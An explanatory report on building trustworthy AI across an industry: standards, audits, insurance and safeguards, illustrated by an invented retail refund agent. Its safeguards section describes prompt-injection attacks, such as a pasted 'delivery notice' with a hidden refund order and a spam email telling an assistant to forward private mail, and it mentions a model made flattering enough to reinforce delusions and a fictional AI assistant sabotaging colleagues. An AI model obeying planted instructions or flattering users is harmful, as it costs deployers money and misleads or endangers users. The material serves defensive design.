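# Industry-wide trustworthy AI: standards, evaluation, safeguards and insurance

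## Trustworthy AI as a task for a whole industry

Trustworthy AI is reliable, secure, fair and explainable, respects privacy, and has a person or organisation accountable for it. The phrase entered international policy around 2019, when governments and expert groups began to publish principles for AI. The work now extends well beyond the companies that build AI systems. Standards bodies write requirements, testers measure how systems behave, auditors check companies' claims, courts and contracts determine who pays for harm, and insurers cover part of that cost in return for a premium.

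An invented example shows how these parties depend on one another. An online retailer answers its customers through an AI agent, a system that plans and takes actions with little human supervision. The agent handles two million conversations a year, about 5,500 a day. It reads order records, explains the returns policy and can grant refunds without asking an employee. A software company built the agent on another firm's foundation model, a large general-purpose model that many companies build their own products on. The software company and the model's maker are developers, and the retailer, which uses the agent, is the deployer.

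The agent can pay money that the retailer does not owe, or refuse a customer who is owed it. It can also hallucinate, which means presenting something false as fact, such as a returns policy that does not exist. If one conversation in a thousand ends in a mistaken refund averaging $50, the retailer makes 2,000 mistakes and loses $100,000 a year, not including the cost of complaints.

### Why one careful company is not enough

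The retailer would struggle to discover that error rate before signing the contract. If it tries the agent in 100 conversations, the chance of seeing no mistaken refund is 0.999 to the power of 100, or about 90%. A rival product with a tenth of the errors would look almost identical in the same trial. Economists call this a "market for lemons", in which buyers who cannot tell good products from bad will not pay more for the good ones, so sellers have little reason to supply them.

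Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, built a small online market of this kind, in which 330 people each made thirty decisions about loan applications, suspicious hotel reviews and possible skin cancers. For each decision, they could use their own judgement or hand the case to one of ten AI systems. The good systems were right 90% of the time. The others were lemons, some with a low accuracy score and some with a high score that hid poor training data. Participants who saw only the systems' names picked lemons about as often as they would have by chance, and they learned little from the feedback after each round.

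An accuracy label helped participants a good deal when three or six of the ten systems were lemons. When nine were, it brought no measurable gain in earnings, because a buyer who rejected every low score still faced three lemons among the four remaining systems, compared with two among six when six were lemons and one among eight when three were. A single published score therefore helps buyers least where bad products are most common. Even participants who could identify a good system with certainty handed over only 58% of their decisions. A company buying software can ask for longer trials and references, so the experiment probably understates how much a large retailer would know, though a small shop would be closer to the participants' position.

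Developing AI carefully also costs money, which a less careful competitor can save. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, 2019) lists better data, more testing, research into social effects and, above all, delay among the expenses. If one developer cuts its testing to release sooner, its prospects improve and its competitors' worsen, which gives them a reason to cut testing too. At the end of this "race to the bottom", the companies hold roughly the positions they would have held anyway, but their products are riskier. This is a collective action problem, because everyone would be better off cooperating but each company expects to gain by not doing so.

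The argument depends on the first company gaining at least a moderate advantage, but Askell and colleagues concede that late entrants often do better. They argue that drug companies, which have strong reasons to hurry, do not race in this way because regulation, liability and market pressure have raised minimum standards for every competitor at once, which no single company could have done alone.

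Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reviewed the economics of accidents and found that market forces encourage care more when the victim is a customer than when the victim is an outsider. Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells both an AI standard and insurance, though the company did not fund the research. In the refund example, the software company's customer is the retailer, which will notice that it is losing money on overpayments. A shopper whom the agent wrongly refuses a refund never chose the software and has no contract with its maker. The market will therefore probably correct the overpayments sooner than the refusals.

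The remaining difficulty is that one AI's misconduct can harm the reputation of others. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) reports two experiments in which people read about an AI or human assistant that deliberately installed malicious software at work and disrupted colleagues. In the first, with 720 participants, the story lowered moral judgements of the assistant's whole group, whether chatbots or human assistants. In the second, with 684 participants, the assistant had a name and the groups were AIs and humans in general. The misconduct still lowered judgements of AIs, but not of humans. Both experiments measured reactions to fictional, deliberate sabotage, which is quite different from an everyday error such as a mishandled refund. Manoli and colleagues also describe thirteen experiments by Longoni and colleagues that are closer to the everyday case. In these,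 an AI's mistake in a government welfare programme affected opinions of similar AIs more than a human official's mistake affected opinions of other officials.

Companies appear to take the danger seriously. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) reproduces a risk disclosure in which Microsoft warns that bad data practices "by Microsoft or others" could impair the acceptance of AI. The effect of a shared reputation on companies' behaviour is less clear. It invites free-riding, since a careless firm bears only part of the damage it does to the industry's reputation. Yet Askell and colleagues list large shared losses among the conditions that make cooperation more likely. Probably both effects are real, and the balance depends on whether companies can check that their rivals are cooperating too.

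### From a standard to an insurance policy

Most proposals for such checking join several instruments in a chain, and the refund agent can pass along all of it.

It starts with a *standard*, a published set of requirements or recommendations that anyone can compare a product or an organisation against. A standard might require a company to limit what its agents can spend. The retailer then needs *safeguards*, technical or organisational measures that prevent, limit or detect harm. It could cap automatic refunds at $100, refer larger ones to an employee and record every payment.

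An *evaluation* tests how the system behaves and yields a score or a failure rate. Testers might run many thousands of simulated conversations, some with customers who lie about their orders, and count the mistaken refunds with the cap switched on and off. In an *audit*, someone outside the responsible team examines the system or the organisation against stated criteria. The auditor of the refund agent would check whether the cap operates on the live system and whether employees read the cases that reach them. *Certification* is a formal statement that the standard is met. It gives the retailer evidence beyond the sales pitch, but it describes the agent at the time of the audit and may be out of date if the model's maker ships an update the following month.

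Safeguards will not prevent all harm. *Liability*, the legal responsibility to remedy harm, may fall on the retailer, the software company, the model's maker or several of them. In *RealHarm* (2025), a collection of real failures of language-model applications, damaged reputation was the most common harm to deployers, and legal liability was the main consequence in more than 10% of the incidents. Misdescribing a company's own products or services, as an agent does when it invents a returns policy, was among the usual causes of legal trouble.

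Insurance spreads the loss that remains. The retailer pays a *premium*, the price of the policy, and the insurer promises to pay covered losses up to a limit. At 2,000 mistakes a year and $50 each, the expected loss is $100,000 a year, so an insurer covering all of it would have to charge more than that to stay in business. Insurers care about evaluations because they need a believable failure rate to set the premium.

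Two old problems of insurance apply. *Moral hazard* is the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss. A retailer with full cover, for example, has less reason to keep a refund cap that annoys good customers. As Trout explains, insurers respond by leaving part of each loss with the policyholder, by monitoring, and by making cover conditional on safeguards. *Adverse selection* is the tendency of the riskiest customers to buy the most insurance when the insurer cannot tell who is risky. If all retailers pay the same premium, careless ones get a bargain and careful ones may go without cover. A trustworthy certificate would let the insurer charge careful retailers less, so they would recover some of what their care cost.

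### From the G20 principles to the 2021 white paper

In April 2019 the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which advised the European Commission, published its *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The guidelines call for AI that is lawful, ethical and robust, and break this down into seven requirements. In May the member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first intergovernmental standard on AI. It contains five principles, and its preamble refers to making trustworthiness a "competitive parameter", meaning something companies compete on.

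The G20 (2019), a forum of large economies that includes China, adopted the OECD's principles on 9 June. It "supports" the five principles but only "takes note of" the OECD's advice to governments, which covers technical standards and comparable measurements. In an accompanying statement, G20 ministers said the principles were non-binding and aimed at public trust in AI.

China also issued AI principles in 2019. *AI governance and standardization in China*, an overview by the Norwegian research centre NorwAI, describes eight from a government expert committee, one of which calls for outside assessment of safety and security. It also describes a 2018 government white paper that set out a six-part system of AI standards, ranging from basic terminology and testing to security and ethics.

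In July 2021 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under China's industry ministry, and JD Explore Academy, a research lab of the e-commerce company JD, released the *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (CAICT, 2021) at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai (He, 2021, *More responsible, trustworthy technology called for*). Its preface cites the G20 principles as evidence of a global consensus and describes turning abstract principles into practice as an urgent task for industry.

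Matt Sheehan, in MacroPolo's *Beijing's Approach to Trustworthy AI Isn't So Dissimilar from the World's* (2021), found that the five characteristics in China's definition of trustworthy AI align closely with the OECD's and almost exactly match a framework by the consulting firm Deloitte.

| Property | OECD | High-Level Expert Group on AI | CAICT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability and security | Robustness, security and safety | Technical robustness and safety | Reliable and controllable |
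| Explanation | Transparency and explainability | Transparency | Transparent and explainable |
| Privacy | Part of the human-rights principle | Privacy and data governance | Data protection |
| Fairness | Part of the human-rights principle | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Diversity and inclusiveness |
| Responsibility | Accountability | Accountability | Delineation of responsibility |
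| Human control | Part of the human-rights principle | Human agency and oversight | Part of "reliable and controllable" |
| Society and environment | Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | Societal and environmental well-being | No separate characteristic |
| Law and democracy | Rule of law, human rights and democratic values | "Lawful" is one of three basic conditions | No separate characteristic |

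The definitions agree on the first five rows. The last row is a real political difference, since a system could satisfy all five Chinese characteristics and still serve purposes that the OECD's text rules out. That difference hardly matters for a refund agent. The lack of numbers in all three definitions matters more. The G20 wants systems that pose no "unreasonable safety risk", but the retailer can't determine from that phrase whether 2,000 mistaken refunds a year are too many. *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* reports broad agreement on principles but continuing trouble in applying them, with costly audits and uneven uptake among smaller firms. Even in Europe, the seven requirements themselves remain non-binding, and the EU AI Act's *Recital 27* recalls them alongside the law's binding rules.

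To address this, CAICT recommended in the white paper wider use of federated learning, which trains a model while the data stay with their owners, and differential privacy, which adds statistical noise to protect individuals. It also called for more Chinese legislation on trustworthy AI. For the industry as a whole, according to NorwAI, it described third-party evaluation and verification and suggested that AI companies and insurers work together to measure the risk of accidents and compensate victims, whereas the G20 text does not mention insurance.

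CAICT had a stake in the testing part because it had opened its own "Trustworthy AI Evaluation" programme in April 2021, three months before the paper appeared, and invited Chinese companies to submit products. MacroPolo expected the first tests to be crude and to improve with time. The paper is not binding. Its entry in the OECD's policy database, *White Paper on Trustworthy AI* (2025), still lists it as active.

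The insurance proposal has met more difficulty, at least in the United States. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI site, names AIG, Great American and WR Berkley among the insurers that asked regulators about excluding liabilities arising from business use of AI. By April 2026 state regulators had approved more than 80% of such requests, according to a press report cited in CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). That paper was funded by Fathom, which promotes licensed private verifiers of AI. An American retailer that uses an AI agent for refunds may therefore find that its ordinary business policy no longer covers the agent's mistakes when it renews.

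## What AI standards require

Once ordinary business insurance no longer covers the refund agent's mistakes, the retailer has a stronger reason to ask the software company which standard the agent meets. The retailer should also check what that standard covers. Some standards govern how a company organises its AI work, and a company could meet one while selling an agent that invents returns policies. Others require particular safeguards. Hardly any standards of either kind limit how many mistakes an agent can make.

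### How a standard is made

A subcommittee called SC 42 writes most of the formal international standards for AI. It is part of ISO/IEC JTC 1, the joint committee on information technology run by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). SC 42 first met in April 2018. JTC 1 appointed an American, Wael William Diab, as SC 42's chair, and the American National Standards Institute supplied its manager.

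SC 42's members are national standards bodies, so companies have no vote. But each national body nominates experts to draft the standards, and many of these experts work for technology companies. Those companies can afford to lend staff to a project for years, while a small shop that buys an AI agent cannot.

An ISO standard begins as a proposal, which the national bodies accept or reject. At stage 20, the project joins the committee's work programme and a working group prepares a draft. An amendment listed in ISO's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Using Machine Learning (ML)* had reached this stage in 2026. The committee comments on the draft at stage 30. At stage 40, called the enquiry, every national body can vote. The draft passes if two-thirds of the committee's voting members approve and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative. Members may vote once more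 on a final text before ISO publishes it at stage 60. ISO then reviews the standard at least every five years and confirms, revises or withdraws it.

This process produces a text that rival countries can accept, which is useful to a retailer buying software from abroad, but it is slow. At a meeting in Seoul in April 2024, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) allowed 36 months to amend its 2022 standard on AI concepts and terminology, even though the amendment covered definitions and included no product tests that members might dispute. It planned a committee consultation for October 2025 and publication for October 2026.

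Other issuers have shorter processes. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, drafts its own guidance and invites public comment. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a private business, writes its own standard, AIUC-1. Sensiba, an accounting firm that sells AIUC-1 audits, says that the research organisation MITRE, the Cloud Security Alliance and a Stanford laboratory helped develop the standard, and that more than 250 security executives back it. These executives' concerns may have shaped its contents. Of its 51 current requirements, 18 deal with data, privacy and security, and four with reliability.

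### Managing well and performing well

A *management standard* sets out how an organisation must run its work, including who answers for the risks and which records to keep. A *performance standard* sets a result that the product must achieve. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) compares two possible rules for cars, one requiring brakes and the other setting a maximum stopping distance. Many AI standards fall between management and performance standards because they prescribe a safeguard, as the brake rule does, without setting a result it must achieve.

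A management rule might require the software company to name someone responsible for mistaken refunds and to record its tests. A safeguard rule might require a cap on each refund. A performance rule might allow at most one mistaken refund in 5,000 conversations. At two million conversations a year, that is at most 400 mistakes, compared with 2,000 in the original example. The retailer could use that limit to budget for mistakes, and an insurer could use it to set a premium. Knowing who is responsible would be of little use for either purpose, although that person may eventually get the mistakes fixed.

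Trout and colleagues also distinguish standards from frameworks. A framework usually offers principles for a company's internal use, while a standard contains requirements that an auditor can check for the benefit of outsiders. They admit that the distinction is blurry, and people in the industry often use "standard" for both.

### Four standards side by side

Trout and colleagues compare the four texts that matter most for companies building or using AI agents. AIUC publishes one of them, AIUC-1. They disclose that three AIUC employees, including Trout, are among the authors, though the author list gives four people that affiliation. They say they judged all four standards on the same points, using only the published texts, and they list AIUC-1's disadvantages as well as its strengths. The table below follows their comparison except in the last row, where the public text of AIUC-1 does not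 support their description.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | NIST AI Risk Management Framework | STAR for AI | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer | ISO and IEC | NIST | Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit | AIUC, which also sells insurance |
| First release | 2023 | 2023 | 2025 | 2025 |
| Scope | Management of any kind of AI | Risks of any kind of AI | Language-model systems, mainly their security | AI agents in business use |
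| Revision | Probably every five years | Every few years | No known cycle | Every quarter |
| Certification | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pass mark in tests | None | None | None | None in the public text |

ISO/IEC 42001 applies to any organisation that provides or uses AI, whatever its size, according to the scope in standards.ie's *EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026). The retailer and the software company could each hold a certificate. The main duties, according to iTeh's *Information technology*, a summary by a standards seller, are to assess how AI systems affect people, provide competent staff, monitor results, carry out internal audits and correct what goes wrong. An annex contains reference controls, and a company may leave one out if it records a good reason. The certificate covers this management system but does not certify any particular agent.

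NIST's framework is voluntary and groups the work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. For the refund agent, that would mean assigning responsibility, working out whom a wrong answer could hurt, testing how often wrong answers occur, and deciding what to do about them. In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, which lists 12 risks and just over 200 suggested actions.

STAR for AI is based on the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix, whose first version had 243 controls. The Alliance wrote separate guidance for different parts of the supply chain. The guidance for application providers, such as the software company, is fairly conventional. *Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* recommends reviewing audit policies at least once a year and aligning them with ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework. *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers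 (AP)* directs auditors to check that an independent audit took place in the past 12 months.

AIUC-1 deals with the agent itself. In July 2026, AIUC sent its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators. The response's worked example is an unauthorised refund. AIUC would look for proof that the agent can use only approved tools, that limits apply to its transactions, and that a log records each call. Testers would then try to make the agent exceed its authority. Human approval of sensitive payments is a supplementary control, so a company could conform without it. Six of the standard's requirements call for outside testing at least quarterly.

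Schellman's *What is AIUC-1* (2026) presents AIUC-1, which covers a single deployment, as a partner to ISO/IEC 42001, which covers the organisation. Schellman was the first firm authorised to audit against AIUC-1 and earns money from such audits, but the texts of the standards support the distinction. A retailer still has to find out which deployment an AIUC-1 certificate covers. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, by the security executive Lenny Zeltser, points out that the standard does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which product to submit and with which tools and data. If the certified agent only answers questions, the retailer learns little from the certificate about a version that can also pay out money.

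### One invented returns policy under all four

Suppose a shopper asks a retailer's AI agent about returning boots she has worn twice. The retailer accepts only unworn goods, within 30 days, but the agent tells her that she has 90 days and that wear does not matter.

ISO/IEC 42001 does not mention hallucinations. Its nearest control, 6.2.4, requires an organisation to define and document how it verifies and validates an AI system. As iTeh notes, the annexes include implementation guidance, and the passage on this control suggests that reliability requirements include acceptable error rates. Trout and colleagues are therefore slightly unfair when they write that the standard offers no further guidance. The organisation picks its own acceptable rates, however. A software company that accepted one invented policy in every 100 conversations, justified the figure and kept good records could in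 principle conform, even though the retailer's customers would then hear 20,000 invented policies a year.

NIST's profile calls this problem "confabulation". It suggests that developers check the sources and citations in a model's answers before release and keep checking them afterwards. Citations would help in the boots example, because an agent that had to quote the real policy would be less likely to make one up. But the software company can ignore this advice, and no certificate shows the retailer whether the company follows it.

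STAR for AI treats the invented returns policy as a defective output. Its control AIS-09 requires companies to validate outputs. Trout and colleagues interpret this to include hallucinations, but the control doesn't specify how to prevent them. The lack of detail fits a standard written mainly for security, since a false returns policy harms the shopper and the retailer without any attacker.

AIUC-1 has three requirements on hallucinations, which AIUC reproduced in its submission. D001 requires safeguards such as fact-checking, citations and warnings on uncertain answers. D002 requires outside experts to test for hallucinations at least every three months. E003 requires a failure plan, with a named owner, for hallucinations that cost customers substantial sums. The loss on one pair of boots would probably not count as substantial, but the total loss from giving several thousand shoppers the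 same false answer might.

AIUC-1 is therefore the most demanding of the four on hallucinations, as Trout and colleagues conclude. The published requirements do not support their further claim that it is performance-based because an agent must meet certain benchmarks to be certified. D002, the control on hallucination testing, sets no maximum hallucination rate. myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing for hallucinations*, an independent copy of the control, lists as evidence a report on the method, the findings and the timetable for fixing problems. Sensiba likewise describes a process in which testers find weaknesses and the vendor fixes them before certification.

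AIUC, which runs the technical tests itself, may well apply a pass mark that it does not publish, but buyers cannot use a hidden number to compare agents. Two agents with quite different error rates could hold the same certificate, so the retailer should ask for the latest test report and look for the failure rate. The AIUC-1 text comes closest to a numerical threshold in its rules on system changes, where it gives a change that raises or lowers test performance by 10% as an example of one that needs formal approval. This rule sets no minimum score, so an agent could perform poorly for years and still comply with it.

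There is a reasonable case for leaving the pass mark out, because an error rate that is tolerable in a shop could be disastrous in a hospital. But a standard could set separate marks for separate uses, or require each company to publish the mark it has chosen. Either would give the retailer more information than it has now.

### Europe's harmonised standards

In the European Union, a technical standard can have legal effect. Under the AI Act, providers of "high-risk" AI (systems that could seriously affect people's health, safety or rights) must manage risks, keep logs, allow human oversight and achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The Act leaves the meaning of "appropriate" largely to *harmonised standards*, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request.

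A joint committee of the two main European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, drafts the standards. National members comment and vote on the drafts, much as they do at ISO. The Commission then assesses the finished standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows a cited standard gains a *presumption of conformity*, which means authorities must treat its system as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. A provider may choose not to follow the standard, but it must then demonstrate that its system complies.

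ISO/IEC 42001 became a European standard on 18 March 2026, according to standards.ie, but a certificate does not satisfy the AI Act. The listing for the Irish edition, Intertek Inform's *I.S. EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026), states that only standards cited in the Official Journal give the presumption of conformity. The joint committee is writing a separate quality-management standard, prEN 18286, because the Act addresses whether a product complies with the law and protects the people it affects, while ISO/IEC 42001 also serves the organisation's own objectives.

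That draft went out for public enquiry in October 2025, the first standard written for the Act to reach that stage. Drafts on risk management, data quality, bias and cybersecurity were then still in committee. The Act's main rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect in August 2026, which would have left providers with legal duties and no agreed way to show they had met them.

The EU responded with Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which postponed the rules for listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, by 16 months to December 2027. It postponed the rules for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as toys and lifts, by 12 months to August 2028. Providers gain time, but people who apply for jobs or loans wait 16 months longer for binding protection. The delay also reduces the pressure on the committee to finish the standards. If the standards are delayed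 again, the Commission can write common specifications, which would give providers the same presumption of conformity.

The high-risk requirements probably don't apply to the refund agent, since answering questions about boots is not on the high-risk list, although the Act does require customers to know that they are dealing with AI. The requirements could apply to an agent that decided which shoppers may pay by instalments, because assessing people's creditworthiness is on the list. The retailer could therefore do without European standards for the refund agent but find them the easiest way to make the instalment agent comply with the law.

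### China's national plan

China's government plans its AI standards centrally, though it wants companies to do much of the work. In June 2024 the industry ministry, the internet regulator, the economic planning commission and the national standards administration jointly issued a plan, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated as *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2025). The first six of its seven parts cover terminology, data, chips, large models, agents, products, factories and individual industries, and the seventh covers safety and governance.

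The plan set three targets for 2026: more than 50 new national and industry standards, more than 1,000 companies promoting and applying standards, and Chinese participation in writing at least 20 international standards. These targets count documents and participants, so a standard that no factory uses would contribute as much to the first target as one that prevents accidents. When CSET published the translation in October 2025, it had not seen a 2025 edition.

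Several standards followed the plan. A mandatory one on labelling AI-generated content took effect in September 2025, and three on the security of generative AI in November. One of the three, GB/T 45654-2025, was developed from a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee had issued in February 2024. Unlike the four texts in the table, that document contained pass marks. Testers had to ask a service at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of its answers had to be acceptable. The service also had to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

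The limit on unnecessary refusals prevents a service from passing by refusing nearly everything. These numbers also show that a standards body can agree on thresholds when a government wants them. But most of the questions concern political content, discrimination, privacy and other legal violations, so a high score would be poor evidence that an agent will state the returns policy for boots correctly.

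### How many organisations use them

Adoption figures are incomplete. Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) gives totals for 16 management standards, including 1,474,118 valid certificates for ISO 9001, on quality, and 96,709 for ISO/IEC 27001, on information security. It does not list ISO/IEC 42001, the AI standard, which therefore has no comparable official total. The omission is not evidence of low demand, because the survey includes a standard with just 26 certificates.

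Large suppliers have adopted it. In November 2024, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced certification for four services, including Bedrock, which gives companies access to foundation models. AWS's first follow-up audit, a year later, produced no findings. This helps a software company that builds an agent on Bedrock to assess AWS as a supplier, but the certificate does not cover the agent.

Most signs of interest in AIUC-1 come from firms with something to sell. BSI, the British certification group, now offers part of the audit, alongside Schellman and Sensiba. In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) began to let companies on its STAR registry display an AIUC-1 mark, which makes the two schemes partners as well as competitors. The auditors' investment suggests that they expect customers, but measuring actual adoption would require a count of certified agents.

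Certificates measure only the visible part of adoption. A company can follow NIST's framework closely without telling anyone, or buy a standard and never use it. A survey cited by Trout and colleagues found that only one in five businesses reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents, which suggests that the use of agents has spread faster than any of these standards.

### Can standards keep up?

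The usual complaint about standards is that they are out of date by the time a committee agrees on them. According to Trout and colleagues, the length of task that an agent can complete alone has doubled in about four months. At that rate, it would double nine times, a 512-fold increase, over the 36 months that SC 42 allowed for its terminology amendment. An agent that could work alone for an hour at the start could work alone for about three weeks by the end. The trend may not last that long, but even three or four doublings would change what a safety test needs to cover.

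How much this matters depends on what the standard contains. A requirement to document tests and investigate failures suits an agent that pays refunds as well as it suited a film-recommendation system in 2015. Lists of known attacks and recommended filters become outdated much sooner. ISO/IEC 42001 stays current longer because it leaves out most such detail, but this also means it gives the retailer little idea of what a good agent does. Trout and colleagues describe the same choice between revising a standard often and keeping it abstract.

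AIUC revises its standard every quarter. In early 2026 it merged a requirement on approving system changes into a broader one on accountability, a change that an ISO committee might have left for years. Even with frequent revisions, the text can be out of date. The July 2026 release still refers companies to the 2023 edition of NIST's catalogue of attacks on AI, although AIUC cited the 2025 edition in the source list of its letter to the Financial Stability Board that month.

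Frequent updates to a standard also make certificates harder to compare. An AIUC-1 certificate lasts 12 months, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from Fin, which sells customer-service agents. AIUC will normally issue several versions of the standard in that time, so a supplier certified in January may have met different requirements from one certified in October. An insurer that pooled their claims to see whether certified agents cause fewer losses could be combining data from agents held to different requirements. AIUC recommends that assurance records state which version of the criteria applied, which would help if buyers read them. Frequent updates also create work for small software companies, which have to study each release to find out what has changed.

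The quarterly tests are more valuable than the quarterly revisions. D002 requires outside testing for hallucinations every three months, and that requirement could stay the same for a decade even if testers changed their questions every week. A sensible standard would keep its main requirements stable, put the attacks and test questions in an annex that experts can update quickly, and require a new test whenever the agent changes in an important way. AIUC has proposed triggers for retesting to the Financial Stability Board, including a new model, a new tool or a higher transaction limit.

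Electrical safety offers a precedent for dividing the work between a fast private body and a slower public one. According to Trout and colleagues, Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894, investigated a new kind of fire-preventing circuit breaker in 1995 and issued a standard for it in late 1996. The US electrical code began requiring the device in 1999. But unlike an installed circuit breaker, the model behind the refund agent can change from month to month.

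## Safeguards and incident reporting

AIUC-1 requires companies that follow it to build safeguards, but how much harm these prevent depends on choices the standard leaves open, such as the size of a refund cap and who reads the cases above it. These choices can matter a great deal even when the underlying models are similar. Trout and colleagues cite a study in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted texts from leading models of similar age and ability. The results differed dramatically between developers, apparently because of differences in their safeguards.

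### Limits, filters and human approval

The cheapest safeguard is to withhold powers the agent does not need, a principle security engineers call *least privilege*. The refund agent only needs to read the current customer's order, so the retailer can block access to all others. It only needs to return money to the card that paid for the goods, so the retailer can block all other payments. Ordinary software outside the model can enforce both limits, so they hold regardless of what a customer writes to the agent.

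The $100 cap on automatic refunds works in the same way, but most mistakes pass under it because the average mistaken refund is $50. A thief who tricks the agent can also request $99 repeatedly. A thousand such payments in one night would cost the retailer $99,000, about as much as a normal year of mistakes. The retailer therefore also needs limits on refunds per customer and on the agent's total daily refunds. None of these limits helps a shopper whose refund the agent wrongly refuses.

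*Input filters* examine what reaches the model, and *output filters* check what it is about to send or do. The main threat on the input side is *prompt injection*, in which an agent follows instructions contained in text it should treat only as information. For example, a customer returning boots might paste in a "delivery notice" with a hidden line ordering a full refund. Many filters look for suspicious wording, and an inventive attacker can get past them. Trout and colleagues contrast these filters with CaMeL, a design that separates the instructions controlling an agent's actions from the data it reads. The agent could then take a tracking number from the notice, but the notice could not determine its next action. Even this design is little help against a customer who lies about the condition of the boots, because the agent has to read the customer's account to do its job.

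An output filter could catch some invented returns policies by comparing the agent's answer with the real policy. Software can easily spot "90 days" where the policy allows 30. Recognising that "a bit of wear is fine" is also wrong takes judgement, and a second model used for that can make mistakes too.

An employee decides whether to approve refunds above the cap, so the workload depends largely on where the retailer sets it. If one conversation in five ends in a refund and one refund in ten exceeds a $100 cap, employees would review about 110 cases a day, which is five and a half hours of work at three minutes each. If they had to review every refund, they would face about 1,100 cases and 55 hours of work a day, enough for seven full-time employees, and the agent would save the retailer much less money.

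### The rule of two

Permissions that are safe separately can be dangerous together. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) therefore allows an agent at most two of three abilities within one session: processing input from untrusted sources, accessing private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating with the outside world. An agent with all three can read an instruction planted by an attacker and follow it to leak private data or tamper with a sensitive system.

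Meta's example is an email assistant that reads a spam message containing an order to forward the user's private mail to an attacker. The developer could stop the attack by letting the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, or by running it without access to the real inbox. Alternatively, the assistant could read mail from anyone and access the real inbox, but send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

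The refund agent has all three abilities because it takes messages from strangers, reads order records and pays out money. The retailer cannot refuse messages from strangers, and the agent could not settle a refund without order records, so the safeguard belongs on the payments. Meta allows an agent to have all three abilities if a person approves its actions or there is "another reliable means of validation". For small refunds, ordinary software could confirm that the order exists, that the warehouse has received the boots and that the amount matches the price paid. AIUC-1 allows a retailer to go without human approval, but the retailer would then need a check like this to follow Meta's rule.

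Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers ask whether a company's AI managers know the rule, but their version, in which an agent should "only ever" have two of the three permissions, is stricter than Meta's. Meta lets an agent change its permissions during a session, for example by browsing the web and then losing the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. An auditor could check the stricter version more easily, but it would rule out many useful customer-service agents.

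Meta presents the rule as a way to limit the worst results of prompt injection until developers can reliably detect it. The rule does not address mistakes or hallucinations that occur without an attack. Meta also warns that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail because a user confirms a warning without reading it. The retailer should therefore record how often employees reject the agent's proposals. If they approve 110 refunds a day for a month and reject none, either the agent is excellent or employees are not checking its proposals. The retailer can find out which by adding a few deliberately wrong proposals and seeing whether employees reject them.

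### Logging, monitoring and rollback

A log records what the customer wrote, which tools the agent used, what it answered and which version of the model was running. Without a log, the retailer may never learn why something went wrong, though logging does not itself prevent harm. Trout and colleagues point out that "the chatbot hallucinated" could be the result of a poisoned training dataset, a hostile message or badly written instructions from the software company, and each needs a different fix. Even a complete log may not fully explain what happened, since the agent may have followed instructions on someone else's web page that has since changed. Logs also contain personal data, which is a reason to delete them, but the retailer may need them for a lawsuit two years later.

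*Monitoring* means watching the live system for signs of trouble. This is harder with agents than with most software because a failing agent often keeps running and gives plausible wrong answers. At 1,100 refunds a day and an average of $50, the retailer pays out about $55,000 a day, including roughly $275 by mistake. If an update to the model tripled the number of mistakes, the daily total would rise by only 1%, too little to notice amid normal daily variation.

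Reading 100 random conversations a day would not reveal the change quickly either. The reviewer could expect to find about three mistaken refunds a month before the update and nine a month after it. Matching every refund against the warehouse's records would probably expose the overpayments within days. But wrongful refusals produce no refund to match, so the retailer has to rely on complaints, which only come from shoppers who know they were entitled to a refund.

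*Rollback* returns the agent to the last version that worked. It is quick when the fault is in the software company's own instructions and slower when it is in the foundation model. In 2025, OpenAI made its GPT-4o model more flattering and reversed the change a week later, after many users found that the model reinforced people's delusions. A software company cannot roll back to a model that its maker has retired. A rollback also does not recover money already paid or correct what the agent has told customers.

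An incident plan should specify who can switch the agent off in the middle of the night, who will answer customers while it is off, and how the retailer will find the people affected. Businesses with cyber insurance can often call a 24-hour hotline, through which the insurer provides lawyers, forensic investigators and public-relations advisers. Trout and colleagues expect AI insurers to copy this service. They add that someone must also be able to diagnose and isolate a misbehaving agent, and that this expertise is only beginning to develop.

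### What developers have promised together

The retailer can cap refunds by itself, but it depends on the developers to protect the foundation model from theft and to tell it about recent attacks on other companies. The developers' joint efforts have mostly been voluntary promises.

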